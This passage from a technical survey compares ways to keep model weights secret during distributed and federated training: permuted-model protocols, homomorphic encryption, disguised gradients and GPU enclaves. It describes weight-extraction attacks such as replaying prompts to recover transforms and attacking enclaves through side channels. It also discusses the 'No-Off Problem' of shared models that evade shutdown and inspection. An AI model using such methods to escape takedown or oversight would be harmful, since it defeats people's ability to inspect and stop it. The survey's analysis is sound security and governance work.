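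The choice of test text also matters. On this collection of web pages, Meta's model has a perplexity of about 19, while a new model reached 17 after training on 20 billion tokens from the same collection. Meta's training data was much more varied, so a low perplexity here doesn't show that an attacker has recovered all of the model's abilities.

### Sending the same input twice

Long and colleagues describe a much cheaper attack themselves. Participants see the activations that pass between stages as well as the weights. If the same input goes through the model at two different times, and nothing else has changed, the activations at a given boundary differ only by the bridge matrix:

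$$X_{\text{later}} = X_{\text{earlier}}\,\widehat{T}$$

The attacker knows both sets of activations and can solve for $\widehat{T}$. Each token's activation has 2,048 numbers, so the attacker needs at least 2,048 tokens with linearly independent activations, and one batch in the overhead test had 4,096 tokens. Solving for $\widehat{T}$ would reduce the excludability ratio almost to zero.

They reply that the same input is very unlikely to reach the attacker twice, because the protocol draws text from a huge collection and sends it to machines at random. An attacker who also held an earlier stage on both occasions could force a match by sending the same false activations each time. But other participants could compare those with activations from previous steps and from other copies of the stage, and expel the attacker.

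The reply is reasonable for training but weak once the model is on sale. A participant can also be a customer and send the same prompts as often as they like. With ten copies of each stage and random routing, one request in ten would pass through the machine the attacker was watching. Checks for unusual activations would not catch the prompts, because they would be ordinary text. The attacker could recognise their own prompts, because orthogonal transforms leave the length of each token's activations unchanged. Long and colleagues do not consider this case. A single machine that moved from stage to stage could use this method to join all the stages, which would restore the odds to those of a model with no transforms.

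### What a real training run looked like

Pluralis has trained large models over the internet, but does not appear to have used UPMs. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a public run in May and June 2026, in which contributors with 330 machines, mostly consumer graphics cards, helped train a model with 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens. The paper mentions UPMs as an extension of its approach. The run used AdamW, which is incompatible with the transforms.

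The model had seven stages. Pluralis ran the first and last on its own machines, and about 60 outside machines at a time shared the other five. An outsider who collected all five of those stages would have had 20 of the 32 layers. Rejoining would not have looked suspicious, since 106 of the 208 clients that got in were later readmitted. But the median wait was 5.8 hours, long enough for almost 700 transforms at one every 30 seconds, so no attacker could have rejoined in a new place at every step.

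Avraham and colleagues say that no party ever held the full weights. That may be true of the contributors, but Pluralis had machines in every stage and regularly saved the stages to cloud storage, so the company could have assembled the model. New contributors downloaded saved copies that were usually out of date, then caught up gradually by averaging their weights with other machines'. With UPMs, an old copy's weights would have been transformed differently from those in the rest of the stage, so averaging would not work until someone had updated the copy.

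Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?* lists a further run in September 2026 with a 13-billion-weight model. It does not include UPMs among the research the system is built on.

### Weights that nobody can inspect

If no one can assemble the weights, safety researchers cannot examine them either. Long and colleagues acknowledge that UPMs could help someone run a harmful service without fear of a takedown or forensic investigation, because people cannot inspect or disable the weights. They suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model together and enforce rules on its use, and that the network publish continuous measurements of the model's behaviour. Outsiders could then test the model's answers, but could not look inside it for hidden problems.

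Switching the model off could also be difficult. In his 2024 paper, Long calls this the "No-Off Problem" and considers it the most serious long-term risk of the approach. A company can shut down its own data centre, but a shared model keeps running as long as enough participants stay online to hold every stage. Participants have a reason to stay because they earn money from the model, and a successful model would attract others to replace any who left. Long suggests that outsiders could sabotage a dangerous training run by joining it and sending bad gradients, but better checks on participants' work would prevent this.

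He still expects shared training to reduce the overall risk, because the public would know the data and methods, and no single company would control the model. Keeping the weights secret also makes it harder to copy the model and train away its safeguards. But knowing the data and methods is a poor substitute for access to the weights, because it does not reveal everything the model has learned.

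For now, Pluralis could probably stop a run like the one in 2026. Contributors needed short-lived credentials, which the company could refuse to renew. It also ran the only machines that held the first and last stages. However, Avraham and colleagues say their goal is a protocol that works without central coordination, which would remove both controls.

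## Encrypted training and trusted hardware

Every scheme described so far gives participants some weights they can read, even if those weights are rounded, disguised or only part of the model. Two other approaches try to let a client train a model without reading any of it. One keeps the weights encrypted during the calculation, and the other decrypts them only inside a sealed part of the client's hardware.

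### Calculating with encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets someone calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In a toy version, the secret key is 101, and encrypting a number means adding a random multiple of 101 to it. So 5 might become 5 + 3 × 101 = 308, and 7 might become 7 + 8 × 101 = 815. Someone without the key can add these to get 1,123 or multiply them to get 251,020. The key holder divides each result by 101 and keeps the remainder, which gives 12 and 35, the sum and product of the original numbers.

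The toy version is easy to break, so real schemes also add a small random error to each encrypted number. The errors grow with every operation, especially multiplication, and eventually make decryption fail. Fully homomorphic schemes prevent this with bootstrapping, a computationally intensive step that shrinks the accumulated error. Encrypted numbers also take up far more space than ordinary ones.

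### Encrypting only the updates

Much of the work on homomorphic encryption in federated learning encrypts only what clients send back to the server. In a system that Correia, Silva and colleagues (2025) describe in *Federated Learning*, each client trains an unencrypted model and encrypts the result. The server averages the encrypted models and returns the encrypted average, which the clients decrypt with a secret key they all share.

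The server does not have that key. After the first round, the hospitals can read the global model but the company's server can't, which is the opposite of what a company needs if it wants to protect its model.

Even this limited use lowers accuracy and requires much more computation. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the system reached 97.6% accuracy with 12 clients, compared with 98.9% without encryption. To reduce the clients' work, the system has them encrypt their updates with a fast conventional cipher, and the server then converts the encrypted updates to homomorphic form. This increased the server's computation for each client by a factor of about 15,600.

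The shared key also lets a client that intercepts another's upload decrypt it. Costa, Correia and colleagues (2026) fixed this in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning using Hybrid Homomorphic Encryption* by adding a layer of protection to each client's cipher key. This protects the clients from one another, but every client still decrypts the global model in each round.

### Keeping the model encrypted during training

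Hiding the model from clients requires keeping the weights encrypted while the clients train them. Suppose the model has one weight, 0.4, and a hospital has a record with an input of 2 and a correct answer of 1. Square brackets mark encrypted numbers. The hospital multiplies [0.4] by 2 to get the prediction, [0.8], and subtracts 1 to get the error, [−0.2]. It multiplies the error by 2 to get the gradient, [−0.4]. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is [0.44]. The hospital knows which operations it performed but can't read any of the numbers in brackets.

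A real network also needs functions such as ReLU, which addition and multiplication cannot reproduce exactly. The clients have to approximate these functions with polynomials.

Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection*, proposed a scheme of this kind with a shared key:

1. Each client generates a secret share of the key. Together the clients create a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt, but decryption requires every client's share.
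2. In each round, the server picks some clients and sends them the encrypted global model.
3. Those clients train it on their own records, as in the example, and return encrypted models.
4. The server computes the weighted average without decrypting it and starts the next round.

Nobody can tell from an encrypted model whether it is still improving or whether a client's bad data has damaged it. When the participants want to check, the server copies the encrypted model and adds random noise to the copy, which the clients jointly decrypt and test. Training continues from the original, so the noise doesn't build up in the model. At the end, the server adds noise to the final model and the clients decrypt that too.

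### Who can decrypt the model

The noise protects the people in the training records, and Yıldırım and colleagues chose it so that the model would remain useful. At the lower of two noise levels, the final copy had a test loss of 0.86, better than the 1.00 for a model trained with noise added in every round. This suits clients who own a model together, but a company using the scheme would give the hospitals a working copy at every inspection. Because the server draws fresh noise each time, the hospitals could also cancel some of the noise by averaging several copies from late in training.

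In the published scheme, only the clients see decrypted models. If the company held the only key instead, the hospitals could not read the model, but the company could decrypt each hospital's update and might learn about that hospital's patients.

A better arrangement would give the company one share of a joint key. The hospitals would send the company their partial decryptions of the average, and the company would complete the decryption privately. The hospitals would still need a way to check that they were decrypting an average rather than one hospital's update. Yıldırım and colleagues did not test this variation.

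In their version, decrypting the model requires every client's share, so a coalition missing even one client cannot do it. All the clients together can decrypt the exact global model without the server's permission. If one hospital loses its key, the model can become permanently unreadable for everyone.

A dishonest server would threaten the clients because it knows the noise and can subtract it from an inspected copy. If all but one client helped it, it could work out the remaining client's update exactly. The paper's appendix therefore describes a version in which every client contributes some of the noise, so the colluding parties could remove only the noise they added themselves. With 100 clients, the last honest client's noise would be a tenth as large as the total.

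### How far encrypted training has got

The model in these experiments was a small image classifier with about 870,000 weights, trained to recognise 62 handwritten characters. Llama 3.1 8B has roughly 9,000 times as many weights. Five of the 100 clients trained in each of 500 rounds.

Yıldırım and colleagues did not encrypt anything in these experiments, because their privacy tests required 4,000 training runs. They simulated encryption in a separate test, using polynomial approximations and adding errors like those that encryption causes. The loss was slightly higher in the early rounds, but the difference later became negligible. This is reasonable evidence that encryption would not harm a small model's accuracy, but the simulation does not show how long encrypted training would take. For running time, they cite POSEIDON, an earlier encrypted system that reportedly took up to a week to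 train one image classifier on CIFAR-10.

The theory is also at an early stage. *Revisiting ML Training under Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) proves that a form of encrypted training converges and protects people's records, but leaves general neural networks to future work. None of this work suggests that a hospital could soon train an encrypted language model with billions of weights.

### Hiding the model and the gradients at the same time

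Homomorphic encryption is one form of secure computation, in which several parties calculate a result without showing each other their inputs. One design needs less computation because it uses homomorphic encryption only for the gradients and hides the model with a reversible transformation. *Efficiently Achieving Secure Model Training and Secure Aggregation to Ensure Bidirectional Privacy-Preservation* (Yang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) compared PILE, a scheme of this type, with its own alternative, which uses no encryption for the training calculations.

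Both schemes build on a method by Yang, Feng and colleagues that hides the weights by scaling them with secret factors and adding noise to the outputs. This method lets the server recover each client's true gradient, which can reveal the client's records. To hide those gradients, PILE adds threshold homomorphic encryption, in which decryption requires several key holders.

In the newer scheme, pairs of clients instead mask their gradients with random numbers that cancel in the total, as in secure aggregation. The server can then remove the disguise only from the average. Suppose it has doubled a weight, and two hospitals' gradients for the doubled weight are 0.30 and 0.50. The server can recover only their average, 0.40, which it doubles to get the true average gradient, 0.80.

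Each client also adds a little noise that does not cancel, so the average reveals less about any one record. Undoing the disguise rescales this noise, which would spoil the usual privacy guarantee. Yang, Peng and colleagues solved this by choosing the random scalings and the clients' noise so that their product follows a bell curve.

They timed the methods with five simulated clients on one machine, leaving out network delays. The table shows how long each method took to reach 65% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the accuracy each achieved in a separate comparison.

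| Method | Time to reach 65% | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no protection | 66 seconds | 84.6% |
| Yang, Peng and colleagues' scheme | 2 minutes | 83.2% |
| TP-SMC | 37 minutes | 65.7% |
| HybridAlpha | 20 hours | 67.1% |
| PILE | 40 hours | 83.7% |

TP-SMC and HybridAlpha do little for a model's owner because they hide only the final model and send clients a readable one in every round. PILE hides the gradients with little loss of accuracy but takes about 2,200 times as long as FedAvg. On a set of breast-cancer images, one pass over the data took 26 seconds without protection, 49 seconds with the newer scheme and 15 hours with PILE.

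PILE's encryption protects the hospitals' gradients, but the company's model still relies on the disguise for protection. The newer scheme has the same weakness as the original disguise, because a client could probably use its labelled records to remove the output noise. Yang, Peng and colleagues prove that clients have zero chance of obtaining the true weights, but their proof doesn't rule out a client obtaining a working copy of the model.

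They also tested whether clients could tell which records were in the training data. Clients with the disguised model were correct about half the time, no better than guessing, compared with 72% under FedAvg. But the attack used the model as clients received it, and the paper does not describe any attempt to remove the output noise first.

The scheme assumes the server and all clients follow the protocol. A hospital also depends on its partners to keep their shared random numbers secret. If every partner gave these numbers to the company, only the small independent noise would protect that hospital's gradient.

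### Enclaves and remote attestation

Trusted hardware avoids the overhead of computing on encrypted numbers by decrypting them in an enclave, a protected area that a TEE provides and the client can't see into. The disguises for models on customers' machines were necessary because the GPU was outside the enclave. Recent NVIDIA GPUs have their own protection, so an enclave can now cover a whole virtual machine and the GPUs it uses. The hardware encrypts the virtual machine's memory and the data traveling between the processors. The hospital can switch the machine off, but its administrators should not be able to read the weights.

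The owner needs to know that it is dealing with a real enclave and not an ordinary computer imitating one. Remote attestation provides the evidence. According to *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025), an attestation report typically contains a hash of the running code and a signature made with a key that the manufacturer endorses. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. An owner could use attestation to release its weights as follows:

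1. The company prepares a virtual machine with the training software and records its hash. The hospital can inspect the software to check that it won't send patients' records elsewhere.
2. The hospital starts the virtual machine. The processor measures the code as it loads, and the enclave creates a fresh encryption key.
3. The enclave sends the company a signed report that includes the hash and ties the new key to this enclave. The GPU supplies a report of its own.
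4. The company checks the signatures and the hash. If they are correct, it encrypts the weights so that only this enclave can decrypt them.
5. The enclave trains the model on the hospital's records and sends back the update, without ever giving the hospital a readable copy of the weights.

A confidential virtual machine is not enough by itself, because the hospital's administrators can copy the model if they can log in. NVIDIA's *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing* also lists leaks over the network and from stored checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. FLARE, NVIDIA's federated learning software, encrypts the disk, disables logins and restricts network connections, mainly to protect models on clients' machines, as *FLARE Confidential Federated AI* explains.

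This is almost exactly what a company working with hospitals would need. NVIDIA's *FLARE Confidential Federated AI Deployment Guide* explains how to install it on AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs at each site. However, these documents describe a product and are not evidence that anyone has used it to protect a valuable model.

Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* describes how Google has used the technology in Gboard, the Android keyboard, to find new words that people are typing. That system computes statistics and protects users' data rather than a company's weights. Enclaves also have an established commercial use outside machine learning. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) report in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that trusted computing helps to construct nearly half the blocks on Ethereum, a large cryptocurrency network.

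### How much the hardware slows training

On current hardware the slowdown is modest. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same training jobs with and without protection on a machine with an Intel processor and eight B200 GPUs. These are the times per training step:

| Model | Unprotected | Protected | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
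| 41 billion weights, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion weights, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion weights, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

A mixture of experts uses only some of its weights for each word. In all three cases, the extra time came from encrypting the data that the GPUs exchange, and the arithmetic was no slower. A hospital that trains on one GPU would avoid that traffic. Loading the model is also quick, since copying 16 gigabytes to a GPU takes less than two seconds at the measured rate of about 10 gigabytes per second.

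Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the technology. They tested only one machine and did not measure how long attestation or starting the virtual machine took. Training across several machines could be slower, because the protection blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network. This would matter to a hospital that needed more than one machine, but much less to the federation as a whole, since hospitals exchange updates only once per round.

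*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave an earlier and much higher estimate of the slowdown. Protection made training on four GPUs 8.7 times slower on average, and 41.6 times slower for GPT2-XL. Training GPT2-XL requires 142 gradient exchanges in every step, each with several rounds of encryption and checking. Combining them into fewer, larger transfers reduced the slowdown to about three times.

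Lee and colleagues had to imitate the GPUs' encryption with their own software, because NVIDIA had not yet released suitable drivers. They also trained GPT2-XL on one example per GPU at a time, which left little computation to offset the overhead of each exchange. The 2026 measurements are a better guide to current hardware. *A performance analysis of VM-based Trusted Execution Environments for Confidential Federated Learning* (2025) tested two models on three datasets inside Intel enclaves and also concluded that the overhead was acceptable.

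### Attacks on enclaves

None of these studies tested whether the enclaves keep the weights secret. The main concern is side channels, which reveal secrets through how a calculation runs, such as its timing or the order in which it reads memory. *ExclaveFL* (2024) treats enclaves as so vulnerable to these attacks that it uses them only to prove that participants ran the right code, not to keep anything secret. NVIDIA restricts precise timers and profiling tools in protected mode to reduce leakage, but its security model, which Lee and colleagues adopt, excludes side-channel attacks.

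Physical attacks are a particular problem in federated training because the hospital has the machine on its premises. The hospital's staff can open the case, attach probes to the circuits and take as long as they like. Encryption should stop them from reading the data that passes between the chips, but an attacker may find a weakness in the encryption or the chips. Researchers have demonstrated physical and side-channel attacks on commercial enclaves, and some of these attacks extracted the keys that sign attestation reports. With such a key, a thief could make an ordinary computer pass as an enclave, and the company would send it the weights.

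### Comparison with degraded proxies

The figures below come from different tasks and models, so they show only the rough scale of the differences.

| Method | Accuracy lost | Computing cost | What the owner must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedLPP and FedQSN | About 1 to 2 BLEU points on average | Little extra | That clients can't repair the proxy |
| Disguise with encrypted gradients (PILE) | About 1 percentage point | About 2,200 times as long | That clients can't remove the disguise |
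| Model encrypted throughout training | Almost none in simulation | Up to a week for a small image model | The encryption, and that the key holders won't all collude |
| Trusted hardware | None expected | 11 to 24% more time on eight GPUs | The chip makers, the software and the hardware's resistance to attack |

For a company working with a few hospitals, trusted hardware looks like the best of these options if the hospitals have suitable machines. It can train the exact model with reasonable overhead, and a hospital under contract is probably less likely than an anonymous volunteer to attack its own processors. Full encryption would require less trust in the hospitals' equipment, but it is much too slow for large models.

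The main advantage of a degraded proxy is that the client never receives all the information in the weights. If a hospital breaks into an enclave that holds the exact model, it gets the exact weights. The company could limit that leak by sending a two-bit proxy into the enclave instead, but it would have to accept the proxy's lower accuracy as well as the cost of the hardware.
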